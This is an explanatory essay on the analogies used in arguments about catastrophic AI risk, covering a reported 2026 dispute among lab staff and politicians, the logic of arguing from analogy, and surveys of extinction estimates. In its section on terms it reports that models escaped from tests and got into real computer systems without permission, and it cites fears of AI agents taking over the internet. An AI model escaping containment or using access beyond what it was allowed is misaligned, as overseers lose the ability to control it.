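# Analogies for frontier AI development in arguments about catastrophic risk

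## Who compares AI development to what, and to what end

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use analogies. They compare AI development to something their audience already knows, such as Russian roulette, a risky operation, the first atomic test, research on dangerous viruses or the arrival of electricity, and ask the audience to judge both the same way. The familiar case is the source of the analogy, and AI development is its target. Analogies are unusually important in this debate because nobody has yet built a machine that far surpasses humans at all kinds of thinking. With no record of earlier attempts to consult, both people who are worried about AI and people who are not draw on the records of other things.

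### The exchange of September 2026

A dispute in the United States in September 2026 relied largely on such comparisons. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced his resignation on X. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at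 more than 10%, a figure Tom's Hardware used in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

In comparing AI development to gambling, Coxon complains both that the odds are bad and that the labs are staking other people's lives. His explanation for why careful people would take such a bet, as Chivers (2026) summarises it in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, is that Anthropic believes it is the only responsible lab and so races to get there first. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the post was a "marketing stunt", but he also told an interviewer that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'" (CBS News, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026).

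Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call for a slower pace. But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026) pointed out that none of them named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result.

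President Donald Trump answered on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he went on to suggest that the people now asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds the Russia investigation and Trump's impeachments to the list of alleged hoaxes. Trump was therefore also arguing by analogy, comparing warnings about AI to earlier alarms that he regards as false. The analogy can persuade only people who already agree that those alarms were false, and climate change is a poor example because the warming is real and measured.

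Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, told reporters that the labs' appeals for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He then used the Frankenstein analogy on the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show, in remarks quoted at greatest length in Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). Vance attributed the analogy to the labs themselves, describing people at the frontier who throw up their hands, say that they have built Frankenstein, and propose "a one-world governance structure" as the cure. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he replied, adding that if it was too late for that, they should build the defences and give them to the companies that ask for them. According to Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026), the remarks were aimed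 at Amodei, who had urged Washington to coordinate controls on AI even with China. Vance granted that Amodei was sincere, but made the practical complaint that Anthropic's newest models had yielded a hacking tool and that firms desperate to defend themselves against it could not get access to the means.

The remark, then, should not be read as a prediction that AI will turn on its makers. Two weeks later Vance dismissed fears of a "Skynet", the machine intelligence that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, but warned that frontier models already pose serious cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

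Other writers draw different morals from *Frankenstein*. Patricca (2026) argues in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* that Victor Frankenstein's great failure was abandoning the creature, not making it. On that reading, the makers of AI owe the world continued attention to what they have made, and stopping development is beside the point. Luzzi (2026), in *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, recommends the novel as an aid to understanding and addressing AI. People can draw almost any moral from a story this well known, so it helps to find out what a speaker wants to conclude before judging the comparison.

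### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the work of building them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. A single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and run its research as well as its employees do now. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at such work.

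Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of all humanity, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of a country's people. The risk is existential when the harm includes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Accident risk covers harm that nobody intended, including harm from an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not want. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed small-scale examples within about a week of each other. Fortune reported that models from both companies had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Misuse risk covers harm that a person, group or state uses AI to cause on purpose, as when a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. Altman described both risks in a statement that September. Humanity could "lose control of the future to AI",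 which would be an accident, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, which would be misuse.

An analogy can blur the line between misuse and accident. In 2025 Vance compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a hero of the American Revolution, and called both "dangerous in the wrong hands". A sword does nothing by itself, so the comparison puts all the danger in misuse. Frankenstein's creature acts on its own, so it suggests an accident with a runaway machine. But when Vance used that image, he went on to describe misuse, namely hacking with a tool that Anthropic's models had made possible, for which the remedy was better defence.

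A tail risk is an outcome of low or unknown probability whose harm is so large that it can dominate the decision. A house fire, for example, is unlikely in any given year, but people still buy insurance against it. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from AI amounts to eight million expected deaths, which is more lives than most policies could save. The term doesn't specify a cause, so a tail risk may come from an accident or from misuse. A probability as high as Hubinger's estimate would hardly count as a tail risk.

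### Metaphors for AI and comparisons for building it

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI. He grouped them under five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what unintended effects it has. The analogies include a brain, an alien, a black box, a slave, a judge and a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by pattern.

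Nearly all of these metaphors describe the AI system itself, and they bear on what it can do, whether it understands anything, or whether it deserves moral concern. Russian roulette describes an activity, in which somebody acts with some chance of harm in the hope of some gain. The two kinds of comparison answer different questions. A person may think of a language model as a parrot and still object to the next training run, because a model that only parrots text can do damage if it writes working code. Another may think of it as an alien mind and want to meet it as soon as possible. The subject here is comparisons for the activity, because arguments over whether to build AGI, how fast, and under whose supervision depend on them.

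Maas's summary list includes few analogies of this second kind. It omits roulette, surgery, the first atomic test and pathogen research. It does include nuclear weapons, as an illustration of AI as a strategic asset, and electricity, as an illustration of AI as a technology that enables many others. Both are used in two ways in debate. A speaker who mentions nuclear weapons, for example, may mean either what the bomb does or how governments came to build and control it.

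Maas holds that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only tenuous or more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for metaphors that compare AI to a brain or a parrot. But comparisons between AI development and another activity usually involve factual claims that can turn out to be false, such as that physicists worked out the danger before the first atomic test or that laboratories have kept their pathogens contained.

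### Six things people use the comparisons to prove

Coxon's gamble is one of the comparisons used to argue that the odds are unacceptable. Russian roulette is the harshest of these, since the player could lose everything and gains little by surviving. People also cite the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, because physicists had asked beforehand whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They want AI developers to show that their own odds are tolerable before going ahead.

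The other side accepts that AI development is a gamble but emphasizes the potential benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient in that position may reasonably accept odds that would be unreasonable in a game, so the dispute shifts from the size of the risk to how badly off humanity is without superintelligence.

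Two other groups focus less on the odds than on the precautions. People who compare frontier AI to pathogen research want containment, which would let scientists make the dangerous thing only in sealed facilities and with few copies. The breakouts of summer 2026 made that comparison easy to make. People who compare it to nuclear weapons tend to want international control because they think no country will hold back alone. Proposals for a world AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency rest on this analogy even when it is unstated, and Maas notes that such models shape what policymakers think needs global governance and whether they think it is feasible.

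People who think AI is under-regulated compare it to aircraft, medicines and food. Makers of those goods must satisfy safety rules, and the speakers ask why makers of something possibly more dangerous should face lighter ones. But Maas warns that treating AI systems as products can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing them, before anything is on sale to inspect.

Finally, some comparisons are used to reassure. One likens AI to electricity, which was dangerous but which people learned to live with and benefited from greatly. Trump's list of hoaxes compares warnings about AI to earlier warnings, without comparing the technology itself to anything.

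| Source | Typical user | Intended conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling, Russian roulette | Critics of the labs, some of them former staff, such as Coxon | The odds are unacceptable |
| The Trinity test | People who want a calculation before the experiment | The odds are unacceptable until someone has bounded them |
| Risky surgery | People who stress the benefits of superintelligence, such as Bostrom | The prize can justify the odds |
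| Pathogen research | People who fear escape or theft | The work needs containment |
| Nuclear weapons | Advocates of treaties and inspections | The work needs international control |
| Aircraft, medicines, food | Advocates of licensing and testing | AI is under-regulated |
| Electricity | Developers and investors | The alarm is overdone |
| Earlier alarms, such as climate change | Trump | The alarm is overdone |

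The table shows tendencies, and speakers sometimes use an analogy to support a different conclusion from the one listed. A government that considers AI as strategically important as nuclear weapons has a motive to build it first. Trump's complaint that any slowdown would please China follows the same logic, with or without the nuclear comparison. Vance's Frankenstein comparison fits none of the six conclusions well, because it is about who is responsible for dealing with the danger.

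### How a comparison reaches policy

A comparison can affect policy long before anyone drafts a law, and Maas distinguishes five stages at which it can do so. Metaphors first shape innovation by attracting or repelling engineers and money. The phrase "computer on wheels", for example, helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its early model. At the second stage, metaphors influence which academic fields study a technology's effects, and with what tools. At the third, they help to decide which problems reach the regulatory agenda. At the fourth, they frame the policymaking itself by making some remedies look natural and others far-fetched, as when early debates about nanotechnology drew on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops. At the fifth, in legislatures and courts, lawyers argue over the analogy directly. In copyright suits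 over image generators, plaintiffs called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some on the other side compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would imply that the training was fair use or outside copyright law altogether.

The September quarrel took place mostly at the third and fourth stages. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would put the gamble on Congress's agenda. Trump used the word "hoax" to try to keep it off. Vance conceded for the sake of argument that there might be a monster, and used that concession to argue that the firm that made it, rather than the government, should deal with it.

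## Taking an argument from analogy apart

When someone uses one of these comparisons to argue for a conclusion, the argument usually has this form:

1. The source has feature F, and it also has feature G.
2. The target has feature F.
3. So the target probably has feature G.

Someone who compares AI development to Russian roulette argues that both stake lives at bad odds for a small gain, and that because Russian roulette is unacceptable, AI development is too. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. For example, sharks and dolphins both have fins, and sharks have gills, but dolphins don't.

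### When the inference holds

Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say which arguments from analogy are good, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has yet formulated an acceptable general rule. The entry rejects the obvious candidate, a rule inspired by John Stuart Mill that counts every similarity in favour of the conclusion and every difference against it. A similarity can be real but have no bearing on the conclusion. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, being the same colour relates swans to each other in the same logical way that being the same length relates lines. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody should expect lines of equal length to do so. Counting also invites bias, because there is no fixed set of similarities and advocates draw up their own lists.

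In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed listing the features of the two cases in two columns. The rows show the similarities and differences between source and target. Each column shows how the features of one case depend on each other, and the support for the conclusion has to come from these dependencies. Hesse required that F and G be causally linked in the source and that no essential feature of the source be known to be missing from the target. For example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, and Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

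The encyclopedia considers the causal requirement too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. His guess was reasonable even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve to the thirteenth. Franklin also proposed testing it ("Let the experiment be made"), whereas people arguing about human extinction cannot settle their question by experiment.

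The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A revolver looks nothing like a data centre, but in both cases somebody may be choosing to let chance decide who dies. Under Gentner's structure-mapping theory, first published in 1983, an analogy rates more highly when it matches a whole system of connected relations than when it matches isolated features.

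An analogy can mislead even when the two cases match closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is frozen today, so it matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. If a closer match made the argument stronger, the case for life would be stronger for Mars today. But cold hinders life, so life is more likely to have existed on ancient Mars.

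Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, starts from the link between F and G instead of the overall resemblance between source and target. The speaker must first state how F and G are connected in the source. There must then be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

Case law shows why this is a better test than resemblance. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The customer could not have inspected the contents. One court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than ginger beer is, but the crane case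 lacked the reason for liability.

The AI researchers Todd Davies and Stuart Russell set the strictest standard in 1987. They asked for a determination rule, which is background knowledge that G depends only on certain listed features:

G = f(P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ)

If the source and the target agree on every P, they must agree on G, and the argument becomes a deduction. Suppose a used car's value to a buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Then anyone who knows the value of one car knows the value of any other car that matches it on all six.

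Such rules are rare. Researchers test drugs on animals partly because they do not know every factor that matters. Nobody can list all the factors that determine whether a new technology will end in catastrophe either, so no comparison with AI development meets this standard. Russell, who later became a leading voice on AI risk, has compared building superior machines to inviting a superior alien species to serve us, though he admits the comparison is loose. Trying to state a determination rule is still useful for finding gaps, because the speaker has to say what else would have to match before the conclusion followed.

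### A procedure in six steps

These requirements suggest an order of work for anyone who has to make or judge such an argument.

1. State the conclusion without mentioning the source. "AI is Frankenstein's monster" is not yet a conclusion, whereas "AI companies should supply defences against the tools they build" is. The step has failed if two people can accept the comparison and come away wanting different things.
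2. Name the feature that carries the conclusion, and say why it does. A feature that proves too much is the usual sign of failure. If AI should be banned because it is dangerous, like plutonium, then so should cars.
3. Check the facts of the source. Trump's comparison with climate change fails here, because that alarm was not false. A comparison with *Terminator* also gives no evidence about what machines do, since screenwriters decided what happened.
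4. Check that AI development has the feature, using evidence about AI. The step has failed if the only evidence on offer is the comparison itself.
5. List the disanalogies and say which way each one pushes. A bare list is worth little, because everyone can find differences. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato worries that software managers will each call their own project as unlike all the others as a cat is unlike a human. A difference matters only if it affects the feature named in step 2 or its link to the conclusion. If every difference happens to favour the speaker, the list needs a second look.
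6. Take the source away and see whether the argument still stands. If it does, the comparison was an illustration, and the premises can be judged directly. If nothing is left except a feeling of alarm or reassurance, there was no argument.

### The taxi at the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a case that suits this treatment. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. The paper then turns to Sam Altman, who at the time was deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5.

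The immediate conclusion is that Altman should hold back, and the wider one is that the leading companies should stop pushing ahead at full speed. The argument depends on the possible harm being many orders of magnitude greater than the hoped-for benefit, and on the chance of harm being more than negligible. Häggström is clear that the odds matter, and would not object to a manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 10⁻³⁰.

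The taxi is invented, so its facts need no checking, but simple arithmetic shows that the source clearly has the feature. If a passenger has 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death takes away 146 days of life on average, in exchange for five minutes. For someone who cared only about expected time, the bet would break even at a risk of about one in four million.

Whether the release of an AI model shares the relevant feature of the taxi case depends on the odds and the benefit, and the analogy gives no evidence about either. Häggström judges the current risk from AI to be well into double-digit percentages and places the burden on developers to show otherwise. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the paper's date, and no catastrophe followed. That is only weak evidence against Häggström's position, because even a gamble with a 1% risk ends without harm 99 times in 100.

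Häggström lists three disanalogies. The probability is known in the taxi but unknown for AI. The stakes are far larger for AI, in both the good it might do and the number of people it might kill. The driver asks permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström says all three seem to be reasons for Altman to show more restraint than the driver.

The point about permission does push that way, although Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent fits projects that affect everybody. Ignorance of the odds is a reason for restraint only with a further premise. Suppose you think it equally likely that a release carries no risk and that it carries a 2% risk. Your overall probability of catastrophe is then 1%, and both that and the expected number of deaths are the same as in the taxi. The further premise could be that whoever imposes a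 risk must first show it to be small, or that waiting would teach us more about it. Both are reasonable, but each needs its own argument.

The claim about the stakes is the weakest of the three because it combines a reason for restraint, more lives at risk, with a reason to go ahead, a larger benefit. We can weigh the two by working out the bet for each person. Everyone in the taxi faces a 1% risk to save five minutes. Suppose a new model carried the same risk and saved each person on Earth an hour a week for a year. Each person would gain 52 hours, more than 600 times what the taxi passengers stood to gain. Even if only one person in ten used the model, the average gain would be about five hours. At equal odds, then, the larger benefit makes the release a better bet than the jump.

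It is still a terrible bet, since 52 hours is far less than 146 days. Häggström's conclusion therefore still holds for an ordinary product at a 1% risk, but this difference has weakened the case for it. For someone concerned only with their own expected lifespan, the conclusion would reverse if the AI gave each person more than 146 extra days of life. Few people would claim that much for a chatbot, but some do for superintelligence, which is why Bostrom prefers the surgery analogy.

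A defender of Häggström could reply that the rest of the world goes on if the taxi crashes, while extinction would also prevent all future generations. Counting those generations could tip the balance back towards restraint. But Häggström now considers that appeal an impractical detour and rests the case on people alive today.

The list also leaves out what happens if the driver waits. The ship passes, the bridge comes down, and the family crosses safely five minutes later. Waiting makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety and nobody else goes ahead in the meantime. The taxi analogy therefore works fairly well for arguments about delaying AI but poorly for arguments about never building it.

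Without the taxi, the argument is that it is wrong to impose a substantial risk of death on people for a benefit much smaller than their lives, and that releasing the model would do this. That is a good argument. The taxi supports the moral principle by showing how large a 1% risk is when the stake is your family, but it doesn't support the factual claim about the model, which is the claim OpenAI would dispute.

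### Explaining, suggesting and proving

How much an analogy has to establish depends on its purpose. An analogy used to explain only has to make an idea clear. One used to suggest a hypothesis has to show that the hypothesis deserves investigation. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the compound might also kill pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans showed that it did. The analogy with morphine only gave a reason to run those tests. An analogy offered as proof also has to provide the kind of evidence that the tests provided here.

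In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that people typically argue by analogy in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. The future of AI is such an area, which makes it tempting to treat an analogy as proof of a conclusion it only suggests.

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that most analogies for AI risk give the audience a detailed picture of how future AI will behave, with no credible model behind it. One example was a comparison, passed on by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee. The chimpanzee may tear your face off as an adult, however charming it was when young. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would serve as well. The chimpanzee shows that good treatment might fail to produce a safe adult, but not that this is likely for AI, and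 people seemed to have picked it because it was frightening.

Barnett accepted some uses of analogies. People can use them to explain and illustrate, and can even estimate a probability from past cases if they collect all the relevant ones, without favouring those that suit the argument. But for specific claims about AI, Barnett wanted detailed arguments about AI itself.

Critics replied that this is hard to do for machines that do not exist yet. Barnett had offered an alternative picture, in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" and grow up alongside people, and called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic pointed out that this makes AI sound like a human child, and that the picture is reassuring because of that comparison. Barnett answered that the passage was deliberately evocative and not meant as an argument. That is a fair defence, but many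 of the people Barnett criticised could use it too.

Others defended the chimpanzee analogy, arguing that the retriever is the more cherry-picked example because humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett countered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, much as breeders select dogs, whereas nobody breeds chimpanzees for it. The two sides had now reached the important question of whether selecting for good behaviour reliably produces it in new situations. Researchers can study that question directly in AI systems.

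Another objection was that Barnett judged comparisons apart from the points they were meant to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the comparison is useful even though fields lack other properties of string. This objection is right, and it agrees with Bartha, but it doesn't help a speaker who never says what point the analogy is meant to make. Barnett has the stronger case on whether analogies can serve as proof, while the critics are right that people will still need them to decide what to investigate.

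### Hanson and Yudkowsky on abstractions

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a deeper version of this question in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it went from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

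Hanson compared the arrival of machine intelligence to earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, another jump was likely within a century, and the world economy might then take only a week to a month to double. Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating a trend past a change in its cause. Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, had depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over the research, the old rate would be a poor guide to future progress.

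Hanson rejected the contrast between shallow analogies and deep causes, replying that all reasoning about new things uses abstractions, which keep some features and drop others. The right abstractions depend on the purpose. If a hammer and a mask share a texture and colour, that matters a lot for whether they would look good on a wall but not for how hard they are to carry. Hanson advised people to "test near, apply far", meaning to test abstractions on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. For machine intelligence, Hanson trusted the abstractions of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, more than the ones Yudkowsky had worked out alone.

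Yudkowsky asked where an abstraction comes from. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because you know what its poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. The second kind of knowledge can cover a case that has never occurred. Yudkowsky also argued that several abstractions may fit a good record equally well. The history of Moore's law is consistent with computing power growing with time, with investment or with the effort of human researchers, and these three abstractions give different forecasts once machines do the research.

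Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Douglas Engelbart's team was a good analogy for self-improving AI. The team built computer tools to help it build better tools, and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should take over the world when Engelbart's team had come nowhere near doing so and had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He argued that Engelbart's tools improved while the brains using them stayed the same, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence that makes the improvements.

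Hanson's analogy had a real source with a known outcome, and Yudkowsky identified a disanalogy that bears directly on the link between self-improving tools and that outcome. Because of this disanalogy, Engelbart's failure does not prove that an AI would fail too. To show that an AI would succeed, Yudkowsky also needed evidence about how quickly returns diminish when a mind works on itself. He pointed out that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which suggested that a modest change in design could bring a huge gain in ability. Hanson thought this was far from sufficient.

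## Setting the odds in the gamble

A player of Russian roulette loads one cartridge into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, puts the muzzle to their head and pulls the trigger. Someone who accuses AI developers of playing it makes four claims: the chance of losing is known to be one in six, losing means death, surviving wins nothing, and the player is free to put the gun down. A speaker can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

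Stuart Russell said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that governments commit "a total dereliction of duty" when they let private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). In this version the players point the gun at everyone else. Russell also said that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. On this account, governments could still stop all the companies together. Russell's conclusion depends much more on that point than on the odds of catastrophe, which he did not give.

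Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), an article by the philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compares the odds of catastrophe from superintelligence with those of Russian roulette. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that nobody can control an AI able to improve itself, any more than an ant can control the outcome of a football game going on around it. If they are right, catastrophe is almost certain, and the one-in-six chance in Russian roulette greatly understates the risk. But their claim about the odds rests entirely on that argument, and the analogy adds only a familiar number for comparison.

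### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 Nick Bostrom, who later rejected the roulette comparison for superintelligence, described invention as a gamble with unknown odds. He compared it to drawing balls from a huge urn. White balls are inventions that mostly help, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, but nobody can see how many the urn holds or put a ball back.

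A run of safe draws does tell us something. Suppose that at the start every proportion of black balls was equally likely. A rule due to the mathematician Laplace then gives the chance that the next ball is black after n safe draws:

1 / (n + 2)

After 98 safe inventions, the formula gives a 1% chance that the next one is a black ball, and after 9,998 it gives one in 10,000. It is hard to decide what to count. If the reference class is all inventions, the count is enormous and the next one looks very safe. If it is machines that surpass their makers at all kinds of thinking, the count is zero and the formula gives one half, which reflects only ignorance. The count is also biased, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball might have no survivors to record it.

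In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", which are similar to black balls. These are cheap, simple procedures that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous if a working shield is built first. People can therefore sometimes change the colour of a ball before they draw it, which the urn analogy leaves out. The urn still suits AI better than the revolver does, because the revolver implies that the odds are known.

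### Where the numbers come from

Nearly all published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people what they think. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These answers are still a standard benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) uses them as its human comparison.

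The median is equivalent to one loaded chamber in twenty, while the mean is almost exactly the one in six of Russian roulette. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. If one person in ten says 90% and the rest say zero, this approach puts the risk at 9%. The median is better for someone who suspects that the extreme answers are careless. A speaker can therefore cite the same survey to argue that AI is as dangerous as Russian roulette or less than a third as dangerous.

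The wording of the question also matters. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, explains that researchers received different versions. The median answer was 5% for most versions but 10% for one, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause either outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all of them combined. Different people answered the different versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that naming a cause makes the outcome seem more likely.

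The results also depend on who replied. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many of them took the perspective of people worried about existential risk. If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Selection can make a large difference. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, three times the researchers' mean.

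Newer surveys mostly measure other things. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe makes it the largest survey of the field. Tech Brew (2025) dates the fieldwork to the summer of 2024 and reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while only 9% saw more risks. Asked what worried them most, about 3% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk and about 11% named malicious use. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls this a corrective to media hype. It does correct the impression that researchers think about little else, but it doesn't contradict the earlier survey, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are happening now.

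The press reported two further surveys in 2026. In one, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), respondents put a 20% chance on AI causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so that figure cannot be used as a probability of extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in the other survey want to slow or stop frontier development, but people can hold that view with very different estimates of the odds.

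Forecasters tend to give lower figures than the researchers' mean. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting about threats to humanity. The most worried group, specialists in existential risk, gave a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 pooled forecasts on the website Metaculus put the chance of near or total extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The same paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the total risk at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI.

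Language models have been asked too.

In the November 2026 study, 241 models were asked the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much the same human writing.

Individuals in the field disagree far more widely:

| Person | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
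| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Less than 0.01% | "Doom" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | "Catastrophic" result |
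| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | More than 80% | "Doom" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | More than 95% | "Doom" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | "Doom" |

Nanda's description of the figure as "ridiculously high" comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The wording for Amodei and Bengio comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Most of the other figures come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which warns that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% is for the next ten years, whereas the median researcher's 5% is from the main question in the 2023 survey, which had no time limit, so their views are further apart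 than the two figures suggest.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain the disagreement by surveying AI experts about their views and knowledge. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and the least concerned were the least familiar with those concepts. Learning the arguments could make people worried, but it could equally be that only people who are already worried read them.

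### The aeroplane and its engineers

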